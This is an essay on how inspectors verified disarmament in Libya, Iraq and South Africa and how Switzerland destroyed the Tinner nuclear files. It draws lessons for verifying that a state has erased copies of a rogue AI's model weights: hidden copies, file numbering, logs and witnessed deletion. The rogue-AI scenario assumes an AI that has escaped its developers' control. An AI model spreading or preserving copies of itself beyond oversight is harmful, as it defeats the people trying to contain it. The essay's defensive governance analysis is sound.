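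The inspectors had Libya's full cooperation, sealed originals and access to the site, but they could not establish whether anyone in Tripoli had kept a photocopy. Libya stated that these were the only weapon documents it had ever had, and that it had received none in electronic form, although the network held much of its sensitive information that way. The IAEA wrote in May 2004 that it was "practically impossible for the Agency to prove or disprove such statements".

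The centrifuge drawings raised the same difficulty. In January 2004 Libya handed over one drawing of the advanced type, one schematic of the older type and some related papers. It later produced a hard drive and two compact disks. The disks held full sets of drawings for both types, with assembly and testing manuals. Libya then said it had nothing more. Anyone with a computer could have copied the disks in minutes, and a seal on the originals would not show whether anyone had.

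The IAEA dealt with the problem by asking whether Libya could have used a hidden copy. Its inspectors visited 18 sites in January 2004 and ten more in April, including universities, missile workshops and a pumping station on a huge water project that press reports had linked to secret weapons work. They had identified some of the sites from Libya's declaration about its missiles. Several sites had useful machine tools, but none had equipment dedicated to making weapon components, and the agency eventually concluded that Libya lacked the ability to design or make them. A leftover photocopy was a tolerable risk because Libya had neither enriched uranium nor the workshops to shape it.

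Inspectors could ask whether a state has computers powerful enough to run a rogue AI, since a hidden copy of a very large model is less dangerous without them. A lack of equipment is less reassuring here than it was in Libya, because computers that can run a large model have many ordinary uses, and a state may own them lawfully or rent them abroad. The model's weights also need no further engineering, unlike a bomb design.

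### What the nuclear account left out

Libya's time line dated its dealings with the Khan network to 1995. In early 2007 members of the network gave the IAEA a different account. When inspectors asked Libya about it, the government admitted that a senior official had met Khan in January 1984, when Khan offered to sell centrifuge technology and Libya declined. They met again in 1989 and 1991 and struck a deal, and in January 1991 Libya received design documents and some components. The rest of the order stayed in Dubai after the UN imposed an embargo in 1992. Libya blamed its lack of paperwork on repeated reorganisations of the agencies in charge.

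Omissions of this kind do not necessarily hide anything that still exists. Crail, in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, concluded that they did not point to any attempt to keep a weapons capability, and mattered mainly for the history of how Libya had tried to buy one. With an AI's weights, an omission about the past is more likely to matter now. If Libya had bought centrifuges in 1991 rather than 1997, inspectors could still have looked for the machines. But if a state received a rogue AI six months earlier than it admits, it had six more months to copy the weights, and the logs that inspectors asked for may start too late.

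The time line also omitted a set of plant designs. The IAEA learned of them from former employees of a middleman, and in December 2006 Libya let inspectors see two boxes of microfiche (sheets of film with miniature photographs of pages). The documents described four facilities, including a pilot plant that would have separated about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, which is above the agency's threshold for a possible bomb. They were very detailed but lacked the core and most sensitive parts of the projects. The two boxes were not numbered consecutively, so others seemed to be missing.

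Libya replied that it had received nothing else. It could not explain in detail how it had obtained the boxes or where they had come from. The inspectors found no trace of the plants. In 2008 the IAEA called Libya's account "not inconsistent" and said it would keep looking for the missing material as a routine matter.

Numbering would be at least as useful a clue for weights. Developers usually publish a large model as a series of files, each with its number and the total in its name, so anyone who finds the seventh of thirty knows that there were 29 others. Training checkpoints and backup tapes usually carry numbers too. An inspector who found a gap would know what to ask about, but as with the Libyan boxes, the state's answer might not settle the matter. A careful official could also rename the files.

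Both main corrections to Libya's nuclear history began when outsiders gave the IAEA information. The IAEA raised it with Libya, which then supplied more. Libya was generally helpful when asked a specific question but had not volunteered the answers, so the investigation depended on people abroad who knew parts of the story and had reasons to talk. A state that made its own copies of a rogue AI would involve no one abroad who could tip off inspectors.

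### The chemical weapons found in 2011

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention early in 2004. It declared nearly 25 tonnes of sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, stored in bulk, along with several thousand empty aerial bombs and several production facilities (OPCW, *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons*, 2014). It also declared 1,390 tonnes of precursors, the chemicals used to make such agents (Davenport, *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya*, 2016), and some 2,000 tonnes of ordinary industrial chemicals that the treaty does not list.

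In October 2003 Libyan officials told visiting American and British experts that Libya had 1,500 bombs. The final figure was 3,563, including 742 in a garage that belonged to the head of Libya's weapons programmes. Donald Mahley, who led the American team on the ground, asked why the first figure had been so low. The officials answered that at the time they had not believed Gaddafi would go through with disarmament. Engineers in a host state might also hold something back until they were sure their leaders meant it, so an agreement should let a state correct its first declaration without penalty for a fixed period.

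In September 2004 DeSutter told the House Committee on International Relations that verification in Libya was "essentially complete" (*Disarmament of Libya's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004). She said that "no verification determination can be absolutely certain", but declared with "reasonable certainty" that Libya had eliminated all its programmes or had arranged to do so. Her teams had visited scores of sites and interviewed dozens of people, and the Libyans had taken them to every place a team leader asked to see. That week the United States ended most of its economic sanctions and released more than $1 billion in frozen assets.

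Gaddafi fell in 2011. On 28 November the new government declared chemical weapons that his government had never disclosed, and it declared more the following February. OPCW (2012) reports that inspectors who came in January 2012 verified additional mustard agent and determined that a set of artillery shells were chemical munitions. Libya had originally declared only empty munitions, but some of the newly found ones were filled with mustard. The OPCW's announcements do not give quantities, so they don't show how far the 25 tonnes fell short. By the time of the inspection, the new finds were in the Ruwagha depot in the south-east, beside the stock that Gaddafi's government had declared. Inspectors had been visiting that depot for years, so if the undeclared weapons were there all along, the inspectors had missed them.

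The 2004 declaration was correct in what it listed, as far as anyone has shown, but it was incomplete. Gaddafi's officials may have hidden the filled shells deliberately or lost track of them, though it is hard to believe that an army would forget where it had put mustard gas. Access on request did not reveal the shells, because inspectors can check only the places they think to ask about. The shells stayed undiscovered for seven years, even though the OPCW had reason to deal with Libya's stockpile throughout that time, since destruction of the bulk mustard began only in October 2010 and stopped in February 2011, with 54% gone, when the plant broke down. A change of government then revealed the shells.

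Inspectors probably learned more about the uranium than about the mustard partly because Libya made the mustard itself. It had bought some of the ingredients abroad, but no foreign seller could say how many litres its plant at Rabta had produced or how many shells its soldiers had filled. American intelligence had estimated a stockpile of about 100 tonnes. When Libya declared a quarter of that, officials assumed the estimate was wrong, and they had no independent production figure to check the declaration against. A government copying an AI's weights would likewise be working at home, out of sight of any supplier.

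The pattern also fits Tobey's argument about intelligence but does not prove it. Libya was most open about the centrifuge programme, which it knew foreign spies had penetrated. The filled shells were apparently unknown abroad. Officials in a host state could make the same calculation and admit only to the copies that outsiders had already traced. Inspectors who know of three copies would therefore do better to keep that number secret until the state has made its declaration.

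## Checking destruction that nobody watched: Iraq and South Africa

In Libya, inspectors sealed the most sensitive nuclear equipment before anyone took it away. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in the summer of 1991 with no inspector present, which arms control specialists call unilateral destruction. Its later claim was largely true, but Iraq could not prove it in the twelve years before an American-led coalition invaded in 2003. South Africa also took its nuclear bombs apart in secret, and the IAEA accepted its account within about six months of hearing it.

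### The order to destroy everything

The UN Security Council adopted resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had to accept "the destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to give up its nuclear weapons work. The IAEA took on the nuclear part, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. Economic sanctions would stay in place until the Council was satisfied. In an Oxford seminar on the Iraqi records, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist at the University of Oslo, pointed out that the resolution did not guarantee sanctions relief if Iraq complied. That decision was left to the Council, many of whose members had just fought Iraq.

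Iraq's weapons scientists advised the government to confess because they did not think it could hide programmes with thousands of employees from inspectors who were free to go anywhere. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what foreigners already knew. Iraq had fired chemical weapons and missiles at Iran in the 1980s, so it admitted to some of those. It concealed its biological weapons and most of its nuclear work.

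The plan lasted less than three months. In late June 1991 an IAEA team led by David Kay found trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment away from a site it had come to inspect. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the inspectors left with photographs and videotape. Mahmud Faraj Bilal, a senior scientist in the chemical weapons programme, said years later that he had then received an order to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When he answered that this was impossible, his superior told him to use the air force and the missile force. Bilal gathered his colleagues, went to the hiding places and began destroying the munitions. The CIA (2004) published his account in the report of the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched Iraq after the invasion.

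Iraq completed most of the destruction in July. In their haste, the officials forgot 10 tons of a mustard gas ingredient stored in Samarra and did not remember it until a month after destroying the rest.

Iraq later told UNSCOM that it had wanted to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process". In the chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* of *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) quotes a CIA assessment that Iraq hoped to make its false declarations "correct in a legalistic sense". Once the weapons were gone, Iraq's statement that it had none would be true. Iraqi officials expected the inspectors to leave within months.

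Iraq said its officials had also destroyed most of the paperwork. In March 1992 it told UNSCOM that it had destroyed missiles and chemical munitions, but it had little evidence left to support its figures. It still said nothing about its biological weapons.

A government that found a rogue AI on its servers a few days before an inspection might give a similar order. Its engineers would have a reason to wipe the access logs along with the weights, because the logs would show how long the government had known about the AI and who had copied it. Wiping the logs would also destroy the only record of what the engineers had erased.

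### The documents on the farm

Iraq disguised its main biological weapons factory as a civilian plant. By early 1995 UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of a biological programme, and on 1 July Iraq admitted producing germs and toxins on a large scale but still denied putting them into weapons. Early in August Kamel fled to Jordan. The government expected him to tell foreign officials everything, so it led UNSCOM to his chicken farm, Haidar Farm, and handed over boxes of documents, photographs and videotapes. It also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

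Iraq blamed Kamel for the concealment, but the farm's papers contradicted this. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment*, they included a document dated 4 April 1991, the day after the Council adopted resolution 687, in which a "high-level Committee" gave instructions for hiding the work of a nuclear weapons plant. The British Iraq Inquiry reports that several shipping containers had left the farm shortly before Iraq took UNSCOM there, and that the papers had clear gaps, including on methods of production.

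The documents gave inspectors their best view yet of Iraq's programmes, but also proved that Iraq had been lying to them for four years. According to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004), the Iraq Survey Group concluded that this had destroyed foreign governments' confidence in any later promise to cooperate. Inspectors asked for more documents, and Iraq came to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny and longer sanctions.

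The inspectors' suspicions were often justified. In July 1998 Iraq conceded that it had misled UNSCOM for two years about its unilateral destruction of missile engine parts. That month inspectors found an Iraqi air force document listing 6,526 fewer chemical bombs used against Iran than Iraq had declared. If the document was right, Iraq might still have had those bombs after the war with Iran. Iraq later answered that the officer who compiled the list had left out three air bases, whose records had been lost in 1991.

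Iraq suspended cooperation later that year. In December 1998 UNSCOM's staff left, and the United States bombed Iraq for four days. Inspectors did not return until November 2002, and by then some of the evidence was gone. UNSCOM had been counting the metal rings used in special warheads for Iraq's long-range missiles, to try to work out how many of these warheads Iraq had made. In 1998 Iraq still had several thousand rings that could have gone into either warheads or missile bodies. By 2003 it had used about half of them in a new missile, and UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, concluded that an accurate count was no longer possible.

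### Balancing the account of the R-400 bombs

Inspectors tested Iraq's claims by means of a material balance, which for a weapon takes this form:

unaccounted for = made or imported − used − destroyed − still held

A balance of zero supports the state's account if every entry is right. A larger balance could mean that the state has hidden weapons or that its clerks kept poor records. On 6 March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, UNMOVIC completed its list of about 100 open issues, many of them gaps in balances like this, and grouped them into 29 clusters. For each cluster it set out what Iraq had said, what UNSCOM had found, what was still in doubt and what Iraq could do about it.

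One of the clusters concerned the R-400, a steel bomb holding 90 litres that Iraq developed in 1990 for low-flying aircraft. Iraq fitted the tail and parachute of an imported conventional bomb to a body it made itself. The chemical version held an alcohol, and crews would add the other main ingredient of the nerve agent sarin just before use. The biological version, the R-400A, had a black stripe outside and an epoxy coating inside, except for 25 bombs that Iraq said had neither.

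| Entry | Iraq's account | What inspectors could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 1,200 in the 1992 declaration, 1,550 after 1995 | They could not calculate a total from the information Iraq gave |
| Filled with alcohol | 1,024 | Samples confirmed the alcohol. Documents pointed to 165 unfilled bombs and 35 that may have held finished nerve agent |
| Filled with biological agents | 157 | They could not confirm the number |
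| Melted down as rejects or surplus | The remainder at the factory | Iraq produced one document, which did not mention the R-400 |
| Destroyed in 1991 by Iraq or by coalition bombing | Every filled bomb that UNSCOM had not destroyed itself | They found remains, but unexploded munitions made a full count too dangerous |
| Unaccounted for | None | At least 300 to 350 |

The gap was about a fifth of the declared production. It was also about as large as the 350 bombs that Iraq had added to its total in 1995, so a similar error in that total could explain the whole gap. Nobody could check the total, because Iraq had destroyed the inventory that listed the serial number and contents of each bomb.

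Iraq then dug up bomb remains to show how many it had destroyed. It had declared that it filled 157 biological bombs and blew them all up at the Al Azzizziyah firing range. In 1997 UNSCOM supervised an excavation there and identified three intact bombs and fragments of about 20 more before the risk of an explosion stopped the work. Iraq resumed digging in February 2003, and by 3 March it had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 other fragments. If each base plate came from a different bomb and the two excavations counted no bomb twice, they accounted for about 125 bombs, about 32 fewer than Iraq had declared.

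Some of the fragments had the black stripe or traces of epoxy, so Iraq had evidently destroyed some biological bombs there. But an R-400A's base plate looks exactly like the chemical version's and may be the same as the imported conventional bomb's. An Iraqi officer could have buried plates from ordinary bombs to make up a shortfall, and an honest count could have included some by mistake. Recovering all 157 would still have left open whether Iraq had filled only 157. A photograph also showed R-400A bombs at the Al Walid air base in October 1991, at least two months after Iraq said it had destroyed them all. Iraq had said it never put any at that base. UNMOVIC thought the digging was unlikely to settle the matter and could not rule out that some filled bombs remained in Iraq.

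A balance can also add up when one of its entries is wrong. UN inspectors considered some of the chemical R-400 bombs accounted for because Iraq said it had destroyed them at its air bases. Several people later told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraqi forces had dropped a small percentage of them on Shia rebels in March 1991. The inspectors were right that Iraq no longer had these bombs, even though it had not destroyed them at the bases.

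Iraq's special missile warheads show how much the verification of destruction depends on knowing how many items existed. UNSCOM verified the destruction of 73 to 75 of the 75 warheads that Iraq declared. Doubt remained because some senior Iraqi officials had spoken of 100 warheads, 75 chemical and 25 biological, and because 16 to 30 rings were missing. Iraq said that the higher figure was a mistake.

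Most of the other questions stayed open for lack of documents, witnesses or physical remains. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) describes more than 550 inspections in three months, all without notice, and prompt access to nearly every site. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 ran to more than 12,000 pages but contained little new evidence about the old weapons. UNMOVIC asked 28 people to come for interviews without a government observer, and at first they all refused. Iraq did not hand over lists of the people who took part in the 1991 destruction until February 2003. Their testimony might have been Iraq's best evidence, but the war began the following month.

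### What the Iraq Survey Group could establish

The Iraq Survey Group worked from May 2003 to September 2004 with about 1,600 people. It had access that no inspector is likely to get by consent, because the coalition occupied the country and held many of its senior officials in custody. In *Finding the Truth*, Charles Duelfer, who led the investigation from January 2004, compares it to "a combination of a homicide investigation and the preparation of a doctoral dissertation".

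Before the war, the coalition had listed more than 500 suspicious sites. The group visited many of them, often after looters had been there, and found no stockpiles. It kept receiving reports of hidden weapons, but many came from people hoping for a reward. The group learned more from captured documents and interviews with hundreds of Iraqis. One FBI agent talked to Saddam for several hours a day over several months, and the group compared what he said with his ministers' accounts.

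The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. Bilal's account of the destruction was central to this judgement, and the group compared it with other officials' recollections and with remains that UNSCOM had already dug up. Bilal said, for instance, that his men had mixed 157 tons of an ingredient for the nerve agent VX into the soil at one site, and UNSCOM's excavations there had accounted for about that amount. But UNSCOM had never been able to verify how much VX itself Iraq had destroyed. The CIA's report calls the group's heavy dependence on Bilal "a weakness in our analysis".

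The group also investigated whether anyone had restarted the work. It identified about 200 former chemical weapons scientists, tried to contact nearly 150 and spoke to almost 30 of the most important. None admitted to any weapons work after 1991 or knew of anyone suspected of it. The witnesses had reasons to keep quiet, and Duelfer says some technicians began to avoid his staff after American officials said publicly that they might stand trial.

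From May 2004 the group recovered dozens of old chemical munitions, including a sarin shell that insurgents had tried to use as a roadside bomb, and it expected more to turn up. It could not establish what had happened to 550 mustard gas shells that Iraq said it had lost, and some informants claimed that such shells were still intact. Even with control of the whole country, the investigators concluded only that Iraq had destroyed almost all of its banned weapons. They allowed for error but did not calculate its probability.

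### The cheater's dilemma

Saddam admitted to his interrogators that Iraq had made a mistake by destroying weapons without UN supervision. When they asked whether it had also been a mistake not to disclose everything at the start, he replied, "That's a very good question", and did not answer it.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the problem Iraq's leaders faced in deciding how much to reveal. Each new admission made relief from sanctions less likely, but continued denial also prevented it. Admitting to the biological programme, for example, would prove that Iraq's earlier declarations were false and give hostile governments grounds to ask what else it was hiding, but denying it would leave inspectors with evidence they could not explain, and the sanctions would continue. The least bad choice was often to admit only what inspectors had already found. Doing this repeatedly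 taught them that Iraq told the truth only under pressure, so they gave less weight to its next admission.

Recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received nothing in exchange, "not even a piece of bread". He had destroyed much of his arsenal by then, but secretly, so his adversaries could not have known how much he had given up. Pauly argues that foreign governments were also responsible. In his view, a threat works only if the target believes compliance will end the punishment, and Iraq's leaders came to believe the United States would keep the sanctions whatever they did. After 1998 American officials openly aimed to remove Saddam from power.

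Braut-Hegghammer also found that Iraq's leaders had trouble making their own staff obey. By the end, the leaders had decided to give UN inspectors everything they asked for. Ministers spent hours assuring officials in their departments that the order was genuine and that ignoring it would lead to war, but many ignored it anyway. Some people hid documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens, either to sell them or because they expected the government to fall. Several senior officials did not believe Saddam when he told them that Iraq had no banned weapons left.

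Threats from senior officials may have made matters worse. In October 2002 the minister in charge of military industry made scientists personally responsible for any banned item the UN found. A scientist who came across an old document or a forgotten shell therefore had a strong reason to get rid of it quietly. According to War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War’s Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, American intelligence intercepted an order to clean a site before inspectors arrived, and Secretary of State Colin Powell cited such messages in February 2003 as evidence of an active programme. Iraqi records later showed that officials were worried about residue from a programme that had ended long before.

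An order to delete an AI's weights would run into the same obstacles, even if the people in charge were sincere. A technician could keep a copy to sell, or because he expected a change of government. Another might find a forgotten backup and secretly erase it for fear of punishment, leaving a gap in the logs that inspectors would take as a sign of theft.

### Did Iraq want the doubt?

Other writers hold that Saddam kept the question open on purpose, a view set out in Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD*. On this account, signs of weakness could have invited an attack, particularly from Iran, so he wanted the world to think he had the weapons. He saw only later that he had to convince Western governments he did not.

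The argument has some support. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran and had deterred the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group reported that he intended to resume making them after sanctions ended. In June 2004 he told his FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American punishment for keeping the inspectors out.

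But wanting its neighbours to believe it had weapons would mainly explain why Iraq refused to let inspectors back between 1998 and 2002. It does not explain why Iraq dug up its own bomb fragments in February 2003, gave inspectors the names of the people who had destroyed weapons, and insisted in thousands of pages that it had nothing left. Pauly found no new evidence of bluffing in the Iraqi records, but Saddam may have confided such a plan to very few people, so this absence is weaker evidence against a bluff than it would be for an ordinary government. Saddam's statements after his capture are not conclusive either, because by then he was concerned with how history would remember him.

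The cheater's dilemma explains more of what Iraq did than a wish to keep Iran guessing does, especially between 1991 and 1995 and in the last months before the war. That wish may have contributed in between. Under either explanation, Iraq obstructed inspectors without having a large hidden stockpile, so obstruction alone is poor evidence that a state still has what it denies having. Inspectors who were obstructed in a host state would have reason to look harder, but would need other evidence before concluding that a copy of the rogue AI was still there.

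### Why South Africa was believed

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme, soon after taking office in 1989. Armscor, the state arms company, took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991. A retired professor, Wynand Mouton, audited the work for the president, but no foreign inspector saw it. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from having nuclear weapons, and that autumn it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA without mentioning the bombs. De Klerk told parliament about them on 24 March 1993. By then officials had shredded the bomb designs and most of the technical papers.

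South Africa's case looks much like Iraq's in 1991, with secret destruction, shredded files and a long silence. Yet in September 1993 the IAEA reported finding nothing to suggest that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete or that the country had kept any part of its weapons programme.

The records that survived were the useful ones. South Africa had shredded its designs but kept the operating records of the plant that enriched the uranium, and the IAEA could use them to work out how much the plant had made. Enrichment sorts uranium without creating or destroying any, so the amounts have to add up:

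uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

Inspectors' first calculation suggested that the plant should have produced more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. They went through the daily records in more detail and eventually judged the declared amount to be consistent with them. South Africa also still had the uranium. Its technicians had melted down the bomb cores and returned the metal to the country's atomic energy agency, where inspectors could weigh it and keep it under safeguards. Because the uranium was in a vault, South Africa did not have to prove that a particular bomb had existed and been destroyed, as Iraq had to with its R-400s.

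De Klerk also gave the inspectors access beyond what the treaty required. They visited the buildings where Armscor had made and stored the bombs, talked to people who had worked on them, and watched workers make the two test shafts in the Kalahari unusable. South African officials had little reason to withhold help, because the president had announced the programme and nobody expected to lose a job or go to prison for describing it. Iraqi officials had watched Saddam's government change its story several times and could not be sure which version he wanted them to tell.

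The politics also differed. De Klerk was negotiating an end to white minority rule, and his government wanted to rejoin the international community, so it had a plausible motive to disarm that supported the physical evidence. The African National Congress won the April 1994 election and gained control of the archives. Its leaders had no reason to protect any lie told by the government that had imprisoned them. The IAEA had already accepted South Africa's account by then, but the account became more credible when the new government found no hidden bomb. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein stayed in power from the first false declaration until the invasion. Investigators got their fullest explanation only after he fell, just as Libya's hidden mustard shells came to light only after Gaddafi fell.

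South Africa was less successful with documents. It had also run a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, headed by the military doctor Wouter Basson. When police arrested him in 1997 on other charges, they found trunks of programme papers that the government had believed destroyed. The change of government had not revealed these papers, and no accounting of materials could have revealed them.

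### The same problem with a deleted file

A host state that told inspectors it had already erased a rogue AI would have less evidence to show than Iraq did. An explosion leaves base plates that people can dig up twelve years later. A state serious about destroying the weights would overwrite any fragments left by ordinary deletion, and an overwritten drive looks much the same whatever it held before. If the state shredded the drives instead, inspectors could weigh the scraps, but as with the base plates, they could not tell from a scrap whether its drive had held the AI or other data.

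Inspectors would also lack the first line of the balance, the number of copies made. UNMOVIC could at least argue about whether Iraq had made 1,200 bombs or 1,550, because a factory has a limited output and each bomb needed an imported tail. The IAEA could calculate South Africa's uranium production from a plant's records. There is no comparable total for copies of a file, and logs of past copying would show only the minimum number that the state had to erase.

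There would probably be fewer witnesses too. Destroying Iraq's munitions took teams of technicians and two branches of the armed forces, and the Iraq Survey Group still ended up relying on one man. A single administrator could erase a model in an afternoon. The state would have a better case if it had two or more people present, recorded the commands they typed, and kept a list of everyone who had been able to read the model file since it arrived. Someone on that list might later admit to keeping a copy, particularly if governments reward late disclosure.

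South Africa's example suggests that a government should keep whatever inspectors can still examine. If it has already wiped its drives, it should hand them over intact, with the logs, so that inspectors can check the serial numbers and the running totals of data written.

A government that has not yet wiped its copies may want to erase a dangerous system at once, since waiting for inspectors means keeping the weights for days or weeks. But its staff can save the contents of working memory, shut down the running copies, seal the drives in a locked room with a camera on the door, and wait to erase them until an outside observer is present.

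## Destroying things that copy easily: bomb designs, leaked files and smallpox

South Africa could point to uranium in a vault, and uranium can't be copied. A bomb design, a database or a living virus gives no such assurance, because its holder can give up one copy and keep another. Switzerland tried to destroy a set of nuclear weapon designs, and the British government tried to destroy a newspaper's copy of leaked intelligence files. Facebook tried to have a consultancy's data on Facebook users destroyed, and the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to have most of the world's laboratory stocks of smallpox destroyed. Each time something survived, because the holder had probably hidden it, everyone had forgotten it, or it belonged to someone the order did not reach.

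### The Tinner files

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco made centrifuge parts for Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network, which equipped Libya's nuclear programme. They also worked for the CIA. On 21 June 2003 six American agents went through the family's papers at home and copied all their electronic data, according to *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services.

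Swiss police searched the home in November 2004. In spring 2006 IAEA experts reviewed the technical material for the prosecutors and found enough nuclear weapon plans to fill one or two ring binders. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, reports that the computer files were encrypted and that some of the designs were for smaller, more advanced weapons than the one whose design Libya had bought. American officials told the Swiss that Khan had had the plans digitised and that the Tinners had brought copies into Switzerland.

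In August 2006 the acting federal prosecutor warned the justice minister that the Tinners might have hidden copies in Switzerland or abroad. Two months later a government working group realised that the family still had the originals of the data police had seized in 2004. Police returned on 27 October and seized several times as much material as before, much of it duplicating what they already had. By then Friedrich Tinner had been out of custody for nine months, long enough to make many more copies. An inspector who copies a host state's drives as evidence but leaves the drives behind would make the same mistake.

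The United States offered to store the sensitive documents and let Swiss prosecutors consult them. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, never considered the offer. On 14 November 2007 it secretly ordered officials to destroy everything police had seized from the Tinners, including copies, by the end of the year. It could have destroyed only the weapon plans, but the justice ministry argued that more experts would have to see the plans to sort them, and that sorting could not guarantee finding every weapon document.

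A team under the head of the Federal Office of Justice collected the files from government offices and put them in three rooms under police control. IAEA experts who examined them in December asked the government to keep the business papers a little longer, because these might identify undiscovered members of the Khan network. The cabinet let the agency set aside about 20 binders. Officials destroyed the rest between 25 and 27 February 2008 and the binders on 6 June, under the supervision of IAEA representatives. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, put the total at about 500 gigabytes, in some 900,000 files on more than 80 drives.

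The IAEA's request suggests destroying a rogue AI's weights first, because they are the dangerous part. Inspectors should keep the related transfer logs, invoices and messages after that, since these may be the only evidence of who else received a copy. Switzerland destroyed most of the Tinner family's accounting records, and in 2012 its judges could not work out how much the Khan network and the CIA had paid the family.

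President Pascal Couchepin announced the destruction in May 2008 and said its purpose was to keep the documents from terrorists. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* quotes a diplomat who doubted that explanation and suspected that the government wanted to erase evidence of the Tinners' work for Western intelligence. Either motive gave the government a strong reason to destroy every copy, so the result is a fair test of what a willing state can do.

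### Thirty-nine binders in a locked archive

On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case came across 39 binders in his own office's archive. They held copies of evidence from the Tinners' home, including plans for nuclear weapons.

The Commissions de gestion des Chambres fédérales' *Rapport annuel 2009* (2010) explains how the binders got there. Federal police finished their report on the case in May 2006 and copied it, with its annexes, for their own use. They asked the prosecutors' office whether it wanted a set, and an administrative employee accepted without telling the prosecutor. The office had no room for the binders, so staff put them in the archive, behind a door with electronic access control and an alarm. When the order to destroy the files came eighteen months later, nobody remembered the binders. Copies that had reached two federal courts during the Tinners' appeals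 also escaped destruction.

IAEA experts had supervised the destruction of everything that officials brought to the three rooms. They could confirm that those files were gone, but they had no way of knowing about an archive that the government itself had overlooked.

The parliamentary committee thought the mistake was avoidable. In its view, the head of the collection team should have asked systematically how each document was created, who had sent it where, who had copied it and where the copies were. Those questions would have revealed the police's offer of a second set. Inspectors could apply the same method to a model file by starting from the day it arrived and tracing every transfer, backup and export. This is slow, but it can lead to copies on machines that nobody thought to search.

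Secrecy made the search harder. The justice ministry had avoided taking minutes or keeping documents about the case, so the officials involved had trouble tracking it. Albright and Rietz say the secrecy of the order also complicated any search across the government. The archive staff might have remembered the binders if someone had told them what to look for.

Some officials had assumed that copies survived. In June 2008, six months before the discovery, the investigating judge asked the federal police to help him recover evidence. The director of the Federal Office of Police refused in July, partly because his officers knew the case so well that, with their help, the judge might find copies of the destroyed files. Government lawyers argued that an order to destroy documents also forbade anyone to obtain them again. A host state should instead have the people who know the files best look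 for copies, so that it can destroy those too.

The evidence suggests that the prosecutors had forgotten the surviving copy, since staff had made the copies before the destruction order existed and the prosecutor told the justice minister as soon as he realised what he had found. But a suspicious inspector could have suspected them of keeping it deliberately. They had opposed the destruction from the start, the attorney general had asked the cabinet to reconsider it in February 2008, and the copy turned up in their own building. A host state in this position would need records good enough to show that it had forgotten the copy.

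### Four more years of custody

The Swiss cabinet hoped the IAEA would take the rediscovered weapon plans and keep them available to the country's courts. An agency expert spent three days in March 2009 marking the sensitive pages, but the IAEA refused to store the plans. It said that a state without nuclear weapons could keep such documents only under very strict control and for a limited purpose, such as a prosecution. It also said that destroying them afterwards was the surest way to prevent access.

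The weapon plans ran to 103 pages, or 58 without duplicates. In June the cabinet decided to destroy them and replace each page with a sheet describing its contents. The Federal Criminal Court answered that such sheets might not be enough for a proper trial and wanted the originals kept until the case ended. On 9 July the investigating judge, with police from the canton of Bern, searched the federal police's premises for the files. He did not get to them, but he took away a safe that he suspected held the keys. The parliamentary committee thought a sovereign state should be able to keep fewer than a hundred pages secure.

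The cabinet eventually agreed to wait. The Tinners pleaded guilty to breaking Switzerland's war materiel law, and the court accepted a plea bargain in September 2012. After the judgments became final in 2013, the justice ministry destroyed the copies under IAEA supervision, except for a few papers on uranium enrichment that the agency had asked for, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. This was more than five years after the original order.

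A host state with independent courts could face the same conflict. If it prosecuted the people who stole a rogue AI's weights, both the prosecution and the defence might want the weights as evidence, and a government that had promised to erase them would have to persuade a judge to allow it. Before the demand takes effect, the parties should agree on what evidence could replace the weights and who would hold a copy during the trial. Hashes, access logs and an expert's sworn description would probably be enough in most cases, but a judge may disagree, as the Swiss court did when it objected to the substitute sheets. An international agency may refuse to hold the copy, as the IAEA did.

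### Copies beyond Switzerland's reach

Copies of the designs would have survived even a perfect search of Swiss offices. American agents had copied the Tinners' electronic data more than four years before the order, and the IAEA had copies of the documents it had asked for in 2006. Albright and Rietz report that prosecutors had also shared evidence with many other governments and with foreign advisers, none of whom had to obey the Swiss cabinet, and that the Tinners themselves were suspected of still having secret designs. The Délégation des Commissions de gestion concluded that the cabinet must have known when it gave the order that copies of many of the documents existed elsewhere, in Switzerland and abroad.

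The Khan network posed a bigger problem than other governments did. According to Crail, investigators reportedly found the same advanced design on computers linked to the network in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the digitised plans, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs.

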